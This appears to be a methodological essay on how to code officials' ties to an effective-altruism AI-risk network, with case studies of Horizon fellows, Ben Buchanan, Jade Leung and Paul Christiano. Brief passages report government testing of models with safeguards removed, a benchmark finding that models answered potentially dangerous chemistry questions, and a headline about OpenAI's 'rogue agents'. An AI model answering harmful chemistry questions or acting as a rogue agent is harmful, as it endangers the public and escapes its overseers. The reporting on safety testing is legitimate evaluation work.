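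A risk network defined by people's positions differs from one defined by the events they took part in. The first includes the staff of institutes that exist to reduce catastrophic risk, but leaves out a civil servant who shares all their concerns. The second might cover everyone who signed the May 2023 statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", including senior people at the companies whose models governments test.

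Coding people by their ties requires a limit on how many steps away a tie can be. If each person adds ten new collaborators, three steps from one researcher reach 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 people, about as many as the estimated 1,100 who worked full time on AI safety in 2025. Real circles of collaborators overlap, so the true number would be smaller, but a few steps could still include much of the field.

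Much of the dispute is about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members prioritise preventing an AI catastrophe. The narrowest definition of the network includes only people who call themselves effective altruists, so it misses researchers who have spent their careers on AI risk but dislike the label. Wider definitions add people who have received grants from the movement's funders, signatories of open letters, staff of AI laboratories and members of university centres. Each addition brings in some people who belong to the network and some who only wanted a research job.

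The label "AI safety" is also unclear. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a definition centred on catastrophic harm from future systems with a broader one that covers any harm from AI. Someone who checks a benefits system for racial bias works on AI safety only under the broader definition.

*Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains* (Nowell, Velez and colleagues, 2018) warns that network measurements are highly sensitive to such choices. *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (Small, Perry and colleagues, 2021) reports Laumann and colleagues' view that network data are valid only if the boundary fits the social process under study. The right boundary for the risk network therefore depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a foundation gets its people into government, an analyst needs to know whom it pays. To find out whether a set of beliefs has spread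 through government, the analyst needs evidence of what officials believe, and grant records are a poor substitute.

### Ten kinds of tie

| Kind of tie | Where to find it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Personal grant | Funders' grant databases | Treating a small travel grant like a salary |
| Grant to an employer | Grant databases, annual reports | Assigning the money to every member of staff |
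| Job | CVs, staff pages, ethics disclosures | Ignoring what the person did there |
| Fellowship or training | Programme websites | Assuming that the programme selected for a belief or taught one |
| Board seat | Company and charity filings | Assuming that the two organisations act together |
| Co-authorship | Publication databases | Treating one name among fifty as a close colleague |
| Signature | The published letter | Reading agreement with one sentence as agreement with the organiser |
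| Event or talk | Conference programmes | Counting critics and invited outsiders as members |
| Self-description | Profiles, interviews | Treating an old profile as current, or silence as denial |
| Family or friendship | Press reports | Assuming that people share the views of those they live with |

Journalists often mix different kinds of ties together. In December 2023 VentureBeat listed the links to effective altruism that its reporter had missed in an earlier article on protecting AI models from theft. The list included a profile on an effective altruism website, a grant to a research centre, a talk at a conference and a book club. Sella Nevo, who ran that centre at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, replied that the movement had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably come across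 it.

A yes-or-no code also hides how strong a tie is. Marin and Wellman give the example of a university department, where a full-time professor, a visiting lecturer and a retired colleague all count as members. They would look at how much of a person's teaching and funding comes from the department, and how often the person attends its talks. An analyst of AI appointments could similarly record what share of a person's income came from risk funders, and for how long.

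Indirect funding makes that share hard to calculate. Suppose a foundation provides 60 per cent of a fellowship programme's income, and the programme pays a fellow's whole salary. Under a proportional rule, the foundation is counted as paying 60 per cent of the salary. If it provides 60 per cent of a university centre's income and the centre pays a quarter of a professor's salary, its share of the salary is 15 per cent. This rule understates the foundation's importance if the centre would have closed without the grant.

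Other donors fund government staff indirectly too. The Washington Times' *Former Google CEO linked to funding White House tech jobs*, relaying a Politico investigation, reported that the Federation of American Scientists was paying for more than two dozen White House jobs under President Biden. Much of the money came from Schmidt Futures, the investment and research firm of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The law barred the firm from paying federal officials directly, but it could give to a non-profit that was allowed to pay them. Schmidt's spokesperson said that he had made all the necessary disclosures, and the White House denied that he influenced policy. An analyst who records indirect money from risk funders should also record Schmidt's, or the risk network will wrongly look unusual.

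Coders have to decide when a tie is too old to count. A student who received a small grant in 2016 and joined a government in 2026 has a tie if all past ties count, but not if only those from the last five years do. No cut-off is obviously right, since some people keep in touch with a first employer for life and others leave after a quarrel. Recording start and end dates lets readers apply their own cut-off.

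Ties to a risk network can be misleading if they are coded without dates. Henry de Zoete helped create AISI, a government institute, before he worked with an AI governance group at Oxford that a broad definition of the network might include. A list that counted the Oxford group but gave no dates would suggest that he was already in the network when he helped create the institute.

### What a shared board member proves

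In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grant-making at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. This overlap does not by itself show that the funder and the company acted together.

Sociologists have long studied companies that share directors, and they disagree about how much such links affect the companies' behaviour. Two companies may share a director because one owns part of the other or wants to monitor it, because both wanted a well-known name on their boards, or because the director was building a career. A shared director shows that information could pass between two organisations, but not whether it did, or in which direction.

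*When Do Interlocks Matter?* used company acquisitions to test whether shared directors matter because they bring information from other boards. If so, they should matter less to a company with other sources of information. Two of the three other sources studied weakened the effect, including the chief executive's membership of the Business Roundtable, an association of company heads, but the third strengthened it. AI risk researchers read the same papers and online forums, so a shared board member may tell them little they don't already know. That member could still matter in other ways, such as by voting on who runs the company.

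Another check is what happens when a director who links two organisations dies or retires. If they used him to coordinate, they should try to replace him with someone similar. If neither tries, the link was probably incidental.

### Belief without ties, and ties without belief

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, joined it over ten years ago as a public health specialist and at first doubted that it should concentrate on AI, according to a Semafor interview cited in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. He had about as strong a tie to a risk funder as anyone could have, but did not share its view of AI.

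A person can also be alarmed about AI risks without belonging to the network. After hearing testimony on those risks in 2023, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". The witnesses included a researcher from RAND, which received funding from Open Philanthropy, so Romney's alarm may show that the network can persuade people outside it.

Policy positions are no better a guide to membership in the risk network. Many effective altruists want to restrict sales of advanced chips to China because they worry about how its government would use AI. Many national security hawks who have never thought much about AI catastrophe also support these restrictions. An analyst who treats support for export controls as a sign of membership will wrongly count many of Washington's China specialists as members.

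People may have reasons to misstate their affiliation. Berger said the name "effective altruism" now had "a lot of baggage", so someone may drop the label while keeping the beliefs. A job applicant might once have exaggerated an interest in the movement to please a funder. A denial is evidence against a tie, but it isn't conclusive. An analyst who treats a denial as proof of concealment makes the claim of a tie impossible to disprove, and Dahl objected to theories of hidden rulers for the same reason.

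### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives people with technical skills about ten weeks of training, helps them find a host in government or a think tank, and pays them for a year or two. Open Philanthropy funded the first group in 2022 with almost $3 million.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) made the Horizon fellowship programme famous. It reported that Horizon fellows worked in several federal departments and in the offices of the three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms, such as bias, and towards distant catastrophes. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy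 interests.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the organisation did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

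These statements are compatible if shared interest was welcome but not required. The document is fair evidence that the first group leaned towards people interested in catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence about later groups, because Horizon became independent and the wording disappeared from its website. Even without screening, a programme that started inside Open Philanthropy would attract applicants who already knew Open Philanthropy. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants could show whether selection added to this effect.

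The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) gives Zwetsloot's account at greater length. Horizon had other donors by then, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and its policy was to refuse money from anyone who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. One fellow had helped run the government's programme of free Covid home tests and masks. Congressional aides told Politico that a second fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science, and that a third, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI. Listing every fellow as an AI risk advocate inside government would misdescribe these three.

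The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It reported a $2.9 million start-up grant from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another non-profit run by the same couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A person close to Horizon said that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. Horizon said that it did not advance policy positions and that host organisations decided what fellows worked on.

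The headline says the non-profit "secured influence", but the article mostly documents placements. Its best example is Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. That is a reason to look for drafts of the bill and for anything Banks said about chips before the fellow arrived.

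The two newspaper reports are also not fully independent. The Examiner's quotation from Stretton appeared word for word in Politico two years earlier, as did part of Horizon's defence, that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals".

The evidence supports coding a dated fellowship tie for each fellow and an indirect funding tie to Moskovitz and Tuna, but not coding any fellow's beliefs unless the fellow has published them.

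### Ben Buchanan's salary

Horizon pays its own fellows, but Georgetown University kept paying the salary and benefits of Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, and the federal government repaid the university every month. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought Buchanan in from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes this arrangement, drawing on records the newspaper obtained under freedom of information law.

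Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding. But if the government repaid Georgetown in full, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, so an entry reading "salary paid by Open Philanthropy" would be wrong. The accurate entries are that he worked at a centre funded largely by a risk funder, and that he kept a link to Georgetown while he was in government.

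There was also a personal tie, since Matheny hired someone from the centre he had founded. That could be favouritism, or Matheny could have known from experience who was good. The law exists partly to fill posts that need specialised skills.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Senator Ted Cruz had argued in 2024 that such arrangements let fellows shape policy to benefit their organisations' funders. The Examiner conceded that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean that the centre or its donors dictated their opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

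The policy at issue was the restriction of chip exports to China, which Semafor credited partly to Buchanan. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in a 2025 letter the company urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. The letter came more than two years after the first controls, so it can't have caused them. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan says he became convinced that computing power would decide the contest between 2018 and 2020, before Anthropic existed. This is his own recollection, and the period overlaps with CSET's first years, so it doesn't rule out that Open Philanthropy's money affected the centre's research agenda. Comparing what he published before and after he joined CSET would be a better test.

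People outside the network also came to favour the controls. In November 2026, Buchanan said in NPR's *Ex-White House AI adviser weighs in on national security* (2026) that Trump had loosened them in 2025 but had just restored something closer to Biden's rules because of a chip-smuggling scandal. It would be strange to call that a victory for Open Philanthropy, or to treat the policy as belonging to the network when Biden adopted it.

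Buchanan helped to shape the 2023 executive order on AI, but the salary records don't show whether the network influenced it. The evidence for a link concerns RAND, which Matheny was running by then and which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. According to the Examiner's 2025 article, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's work had "informed" a forthcoming White House action. Nevo told VentureBeat that his own centre had not been involved, and pointed out that the order's provisions on protecting models from theft repeated commitments that companies had made months before his team's report. Matheny's claim may be true of other parts of the order, but showing that RAND's influence came through Buchanan would require drafts or messages that passed between them.

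### Whether a job at Anthropic is a tie

When Anthropic started in 2021, working there was a good indicator of someone's social circle. Moskovitz invested in its first large funding round, of $124 million. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Since then the company has become a major AI supplier with many kinds of employee, and an engineer who joined in 2026 to make the software run faster may never have thought about extinction risk.

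A job at Anthropic can tie an official to the business, to the risk network or to both, and the two ties should affect the official's behaviour differently. An official loyal to the business would favour Anthropic over OpenAI or Google, while one who shares the network's concerns would favour caution even when it costs Anthropic money.

Many policies don't help to tell the two motives apart. In 2023 some senators proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench a few large companies, including Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and help smaller rivals. Matheny, then one of the trustees who could appoint some of Anthropic's board, recommended licensing to Congress. Jack Clark, one of the company's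 founders, opposed it. An official's support for licensing therefore wouldn't show which tie had influenced the official, or whether either had.

A decision is more useful as evidence of an appointee's motives when those motives would lead to different choices. If a government tester who used to work at Anthropic finds a serious fault in an Anthropic model and recommends delaying its release, that is evidence against loyalty to the company's business interests. Praise for the company's safeguards wouldn't show whether the tester is loyal, because the safeguards might be good.

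An official who has kept shares in the company also has a financial interest, whatever she believes. She may become a funder too, since many of Anthropic's founders and staff are expected to give money away. TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Moskovitz moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

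An analyst should put jobs at AI laboratories in a separate category and record the employer, the dates, the duties and any shares held. The analyst has to apply the same rule to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as to Anthropic. Otherwise the results will reflect current politics, such as the dispute with Anthropic that reportedly led to Collin Burns losing his post at CAISI.

### When the names change

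Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A search for the new name will miss most of the older articles about its grants. A careless merger of two datasets could also count the funder twice, so that a researcher with one grant appears to have two backers. The usual remedy is to give each organisation a permanent code and list its names with their dates.

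Coefficient also funds a lot of work unrelated to AI. TNW reported that Coefficient expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it through global health charities that GiveWell recommends. A malaria researcher with a Coefficient grant has no useful tie to AI risk work, so the grant's purpose needs its own column. Coefficient's overlap with Anthropic's circle has led to another label, which Berger rejected, telling Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

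### Network maps and their makers

Political opponents have drawn the widest maps of these networks. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* groups Anthropic's founders, board, investors and employees with Moskovitz and several Democratic donors and non-profits. Bull Moose Project writes as a supporter of the Trump administration and warns that this network threatens Republican chances in the 2026 elections, so it has an interest in making the network look large and partisan.

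The report's own figures show how much the picture of a network depends on what is counted. The donors had spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion, so about 86 per cent of the money in the report's title had not yet been spent. According to the report, 99.8 per cent of the donors' political giving went to Democrats, but nine of the 15 Horizon fellows the Examiner counted in congressional offices worked for Republicans. The network therefore looks almost entirely Democratic if an analyst counts donations, but slightly Republican if the analyst counts placements.

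Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, defined the network by shared ideas and practices. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four activities through which its members sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper explains how people come to share assumptions much better than the Bull Moose report does. But it describes a culture and has no test for whether a particular official belongs to it, and reading the forums is not enough to show this because even a long-time reader may disagree with most of the posts.

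Ahmed has an interest too. Her biography at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists earlier work for the AI Now Institute, which studies the present-day social effects of AI and often criticises AI companies. According to the description of a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she explains that the community is sustained by an urgency it keeps reproducing. Her interest doesn't make the paper wrong, but it is a reason to check whether people inside the community would recognise the description, just as one should check Horizon's account of itself with outsiders. Horizon and Coefficient gain from a narrow boundary because it makes them look like ordinary charities meeting a need.

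### Two coders and fifty people

Even with an agreed boundary, coders make mistakes. In an invented example, two coders read the files of the same 50 appointees, and each marks 20 as tied to the network. They agree on 40 people, marking the same 15 as tied and the same 25 as not tied, but each also marks five people as tied whom the other doesn't.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If each coder marked 40 per cent of the people at random, both would say "tied" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time and both would say "not tied" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 52 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that:

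κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

The coders achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Many researchers would call this moderate and rewrite the instructions before continuing. They can usually find what is wrong with the instructions by looking at the ten disputed cases. For example, one coder may have counted laboratory staff while the other didn't.

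A high kappa wouldn't prove that the coders were right. If both relied on the same newspaper article, they would agree perfectly and repeat its errors. To measure accuracy, someone has to investigate a sample of people thoroughly, with interviews and full CVs, and compare the results with the coders' quick judgements. The comparison gives the coders' sensitivity, which is the share of people with a tie whom they find, and their specificity, which is the share of people without one whom they correctly leave unmarked.

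Suppose that 20 of 100 appointees really have a tie, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.85. The coders find 18 of the 20. They also wrongly mark 12 of the other 80. The measured share is therefore 30 per cent, half as much again as the truth. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct it:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20

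The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. With a specificity of 0.80, the same measured share would give a true share of 14 per cent, and with 0.90 it would give 25 per cent. The correction also applies only to the total. Of the 30 people marked as tied, 12 have no tie, and the formula can't identify them.

Errors matter more when coders investigate some people more thoroughly than others. Suppose the true share is 20 per cent among both the appointees and the candidates who were passed over. The coders investigate the appointees as above and measure 30 per cent. They check the other candidates only briefly, with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95, and measure 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14 per cent. The appointees seem more than twice as likely to have ties, and the candidate-pool test would suggest favouritism where there was none. This error is likely in practice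 because journalists write more about people who get jobs.

### A rule for coding ties

The analyst should write down the network's boundaries before collecting names. A narrow boundary might include people who describe themselves as part of the movement, and people who have had a grant or job from an organisation that exists mainly to reduce severe AI risks. A wide one might add people from the field's fellowships and university centres, signatories, and safety researchers at AI companies.

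For each person, a researcher then records every tie separately, with its type, its start and end dates, the amount of any money, and a copy of the source. Beliefs go in a separate column, which stays blank unless the person has stated them. A second researcher removes government posts from the files and mixes the appointees' files with those of comparable people who were not appointed. Two coders apply both boundaries without being told who was appointed. They will recognise a few famous names, so the analyst should report the results with and without those people.

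The table applies these boundaries to four people whose careers are public. They are illustrations and not a sample.

| Person and date of post | Recorded tie | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2024 | Founded the Alignment Research Center | Yes | Yes |
| Ben Buchanan, 2021 | Job at CSET | No | Yes |
| Collin Burns, 2026 | Research at OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Henry de Zoete, before July 2024 | None found | No | No |
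| Henry de Zoete, August 2026 | Work with an AI governance group at Oxford | No | Yes |

If we use de Zoete's later post, one of the four has a tie under the narrow boundary and all four do under the wide one. Both 25 and 100 per cent are accurate, so a report should give them together. It should also give both figures for the comparison group, because the wide boundary raises the share of candidates with ties too.

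Labelling people by association can hurt them. A researcher wrongly listed as connected to an unpopular movement may lose a post or never get an interview, and may not find out why. Even an accurate entry can mislead if readers take a grant to her employer as a sign of her politics. British data protection law gives special protection to information that reveals political opinions or philosophical beliefs, and a file on who fears an AI catastrophe could well contain both. Most questions about appointments need only totals, so the analyst can usually publish those and keep names private. Where a name is necessary, the entry should give the tie and its date, as in "worked at CSET until 2021", and the person should have a chance to correct it before publication.

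## Reading the markers together

An analyst can seldom tell from a single marker whether an appointment reflects influence, access or expertise supply. An analyst who combines several markers needs to record which evidence is missing, because the public file on most AI appointees lacks more of the evidence than it contains.

### The coding sheet

Each sheet covers one person in one post and names one decision that the post might have affected. Ties to the risk network go on a separate form, so the person coding the post's effects need not know about them.

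| Item | Permitted values | Evidence that would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring reason | Scarce skill, representation, loyalty, a wish to hear the person, mixed, unknown | Job requirements, shortlist, panel notes |
| Decision rights | Any of initiate, ratify, implement and monitor; none; unknown | Delegation letter, dated instructions |
| Budget control | Commits money, hires staff, steers grants, none, unknown | Delegated budget, grant panel records |
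| Survival | Yes, no or unknown, separately for person, post, unit and programme | Reappointments, renewed contracts, later organisation charts |
| Traceable outputs | Changed a decision, used without a proven change, produced but not known to be used, none, unknown | Drafts, test reports, minutes |
| Direction of policy change | Towards the network's earlier requests, away from them, mixed, no change, unknown | A list of requests from before the appointment, compared with the outcome |

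"None" means that the analyst looked where evidence should have been and found nothing. "Unknown" means that nobody has looked, the record is closed, or the sources conflict, and the coder should note which. Every entry needs a date and a source.

### Why a profile is better than a score

Adding up the markers can give a misleading picture of influence. Suppose an appointee gets one point each for having a decision right, a budget, a job that outlasts an election, and a traceable output. The head of a testing unit could score four without changing anything outside the laboratory. In May 2026 David Sacks no longer held his White House post and had no formal power over Trump's executive order on AI or budget for it. He would score one at most, for the shorter testing window, although his phone call probably helped to change what the President signed.

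A total also hides missing evidence. Someone with two positive entries and two negative ones scores two, and so does someone with two positive entries and two unknowns, whose true score could be anything from two to four.

A single appointment can involve influence, access and expertise supply at once, and a researcher may have influence one year and only access the next, so sorting appointments into three separate categories would not work.

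A profile is harder to summarise when there are 200 people to compare, and a partisan can quote whichever cell suits the argument. Publishing the results for every row, with the unknowns counted separately, mostly solves these problems. It also helps to choose which decision to study before looking at what happened.

### Counting one fact twice

Markers can add up to a strong case, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in the form of odds:

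odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of marker 1 × strength of marker 2

A marker's strength is how many times more likely it is to appear if the appointee had influence than if she did not. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking that one in five such appointees has influence (odds of 1 to 4), and then finds two markers, each with a strength of four.

If the markers are independent: 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1

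If the second only repeats the first: 1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1, or odds of 1 to 1

The same file therefore supports a probability of 80 per cent or of 50 per cent, depending on how the two markers are related.

Most pairs fall between these extremes, so the strength of the second marker depends on how well it separates people who already show the first. For example, the first marker might be a direct reporting line to a minister and the second the minister's public praise. If ministers praise 90 per cent of the influential advisers who report to them and 60 per cent of the other advisers who do, praise multiplies the odds of influence by only 1.5. That raises them from even to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent.

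To check whether two markers are separate evidence, a coder can ask whether the second could easily have been different once the first was known. A unit that closes normally ends its testing programme too, so recording both in the survival row comes close to recording one fact twice. One delegation letter may grant both a decision right and a budget. Since CAISI stopped publishing, "no public report" and "no traceable output" have meant the same thing.

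Repeated reports cause the same problem. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) described Collin Burns's removal after four days in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. His letter adds to the Washington Post's report only if he had his own source.

Two markers can also share a cause. For example, a newly worried government might give a researcher direct access to the minister and double her unit's budget in the same week. The two markers together are then little better evidence of her influence than either one alone.

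### Jade Leung

Leung held central roles in AI governance before she joined the British government. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she helped found GovAI, a research group that was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. She next worked on governance and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She then helped set up AISI and became its chief technology officer.

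Her doctorate is in AI governance, though that title suggests an engineer. She also co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Few people at the time had both thought about such tests in detail and worked inside a leading AI company, so her scarce skill is a plausible reason for hiring her. How AISI recruited her is unknown. Winning an open competition would strengthen the case for skill. If a former colleague invited her, it would be hard to tell whether she was hired for her skill or her connections.

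In August 2025 Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser. Markson (2025) wrote in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she would report directly to Starmer and to the science secretary, Peter Kyle, and split her time between Downing Street and AISI. By then ministers could judge her on her work in government, which probably mattered more to them than her earlier jobs.

Her decision rights differed between the two posts. The Cabinet Office credits her with helping to build AISI's research capability and its programme of work, which suggests that she could propose tests and see them carried out. In Downing Street she had a direct line to the Prime Minister, which is good evidence of access. None of the announcements mentions any power to approve decisions or states whether she was a special adviser, a role that is legally barred from authorising spending. Her control over budgets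 is unknown in both posts.

Leung served under three Prime Ministers, counting her time at AISI, which opened under Rishi Sunak. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle within weeks of Leung's appointment as adviser, as Transformer noted. In July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer and abolished the science department, and Leung stayed for another two months. A new Prime Minister can easily replace a personal adviser, so this is some evidence that Burnham found her useful, though by September he may not yet have considered whether to keep her.

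She then gave up both full-time jobs, citing personal circumstances, and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Her predecessor as adviser, Matt Clifford, had also left for personal reasons, according to Markson. These reasons may be true, but officials cite them so often that they are weak evidence of why anyone left.

Leung's new posts look advisory. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* described Ian Hogarth as AISI's chair after Burnham's reorganisation, so she is probably his deputy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce, and Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) reported that the government had given few details of the taskforce's remit. Leung also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Her posts suggest that she has moved from regular to less frequent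 access to the Prime Minister. Minutes showing that AISI's leaders still bring their main decisions to her would change that reading.

### What ministers credited to Leung

When Leung stepped back, Burnham said Britain was better prepared for AI thanks to her. Narayan credited her with building AISI into a world-leading institution, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Both tributes appeared in one Cabinet Office announcement, so they count as one marker. It is a weak marker because ministers praise nearly every adviser who leaves on good terms.

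The dates don't support the claim about Growth Zones if it means that the policy came from Leung. The government adopted it in January 2025 as part of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clifford had written. According to TechRound, he led the data-centre initiative before Leung took over. Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) noted that the government was already moving from strategy to delivery when she was appointed. She may have got particular zones approved faster, and a dated decision on a site could provide evidence of that.

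Narayan doesn't explain what Leung did on the Ukraine deal. Proposing it, negotiating its terms and briefing the minister who signed it would be very different contributions. An early draft in her name, or a Ukrainian account of the talks, could provide evidence of a traceable output beyond Narayan's praise.

The claim about AISI is the best supported, because the institute exists and she held a senior technical post there. But Henry de Zoete's profile credits him with leading its creation, and Hogarth and Ollie Ilott ran it. The outputs entry therefore lists AISI's tests as "produced", and how far they would have differed under another chief technology officer as "unknown". AISI's November 2026 letter adds nothing to her sheet, because de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed it two months after she left that post.

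An analyst can judge the direction of policy against what Leung had published before she joined. *Frontier AI Regulation*, another 2023 paper, called for safety standards for the most capable models, reports from developers to the government, and ways to enforce compliance. It had more than twenty authors, who did not necessarily agree with every line, so it is only a rough guide to her own position. Policy has since matched the two papers only in part. Britain has built a body that tests models, which fits both, but the standards that AISI was preparing in late 2026 were voluntary, which falls short of the call for enforcement.

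Her sheet therefore contains good evidence that she has access and suggests that she probably has scarce skills, but it doesn't show whether she influences the Prime Minister's decisions. A memo showing that Starmer or Burnham had dropped a plan after reading her advice could provide evidence of that influence.

### Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the US AI Safety Institute because they feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, one of whom alleged that the agency had rushed him through the hiring process in secret. The choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, although the post was not political.

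After the appointment, Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff who might be thinking of leaving and found none. It was unclear whether anyone had resigned. The objections are evidence that some staff expected Christiano to have influence, but they came too early to be evidence that he had any.

They bear more on why Christiano was hired. If Raimondo personally picked him despite the doubts of NIST's own scientists, that might look like a favour to the risk network. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists gave VentureBeat another explanation. President Biden's executive order had told NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, and Kaushik considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He also thought the order's tight deadlines required fast hiring. Christiano's scarce skills are the more likely reason, given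 his record of building tests for such risks, but a shortlist would help settle the question. If it included an equally experienced tester whom NIST's scientists preferred, Raimondo's choice would need explaining.

His duties of testing models and contributing to guidance gave him nothing to ratify, and no public document shows whether he controlled a budget.

The institute's outputs match those duties. In July 2024 it issued draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and later that year it reported on tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI announced that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards. The announcement doesn't name Christiano. It describes the agreements with developers as renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives, so the minister had some control over the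 terms on which the testers worked. An analyst should not count Christiano's testing duties and the institute's tests as two markers, because a testing institute would have produced tests under almost any head of AI safety.

The choice of what to test would be better evidence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the centre. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A Scale executive said that the government chose chemistry as the subject. The entry is "unknown" for now, but a planning document showing that Christiano had proposed chemistry when colleagues preferred something else would give him a traceable output.

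### What became of Christiano's post

Christiano outlasted three directors, Elizabeth Kelly, Burns and Chris Fall. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and said his government experience spanned two administrations. By then his title had changed from head of AI safety to senior technical adviser. An undated MATS profile, *Paul Christiano*, describes him as advising the centre while also running the Alignment Research Center, so he probably worked for the government part-time.

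The date of that change is unknown. A demotion in June 2025, when Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name, would suggest that the new administration wanted his skill in a smaller role, but if he had asked to work part-time under Biden, the change would show nothing about Trump's officials. It is also unclear whether anyone succeeded him as head of AI safety or whether the post disappeared.

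It is also unclear whether he still works for the centre. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that he "is" a senior adviser there, while Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he "served" as one. The foundation also wrote that, as an adviser, he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Evaluations were the main duty the Commerce Department gave him in 2024, so even if he has kept the title, he no longer does that work. A coder should record him as possibly still in post and his testing role as over.

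Sources can also overstate a person's title. The page for the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) correctly introduces Christiano as the former head of AI safety at the institute, but in the recording Patel calls him the former head of the institute. A coder who worked from the transcript would credit Christiano with Kelly's powers.

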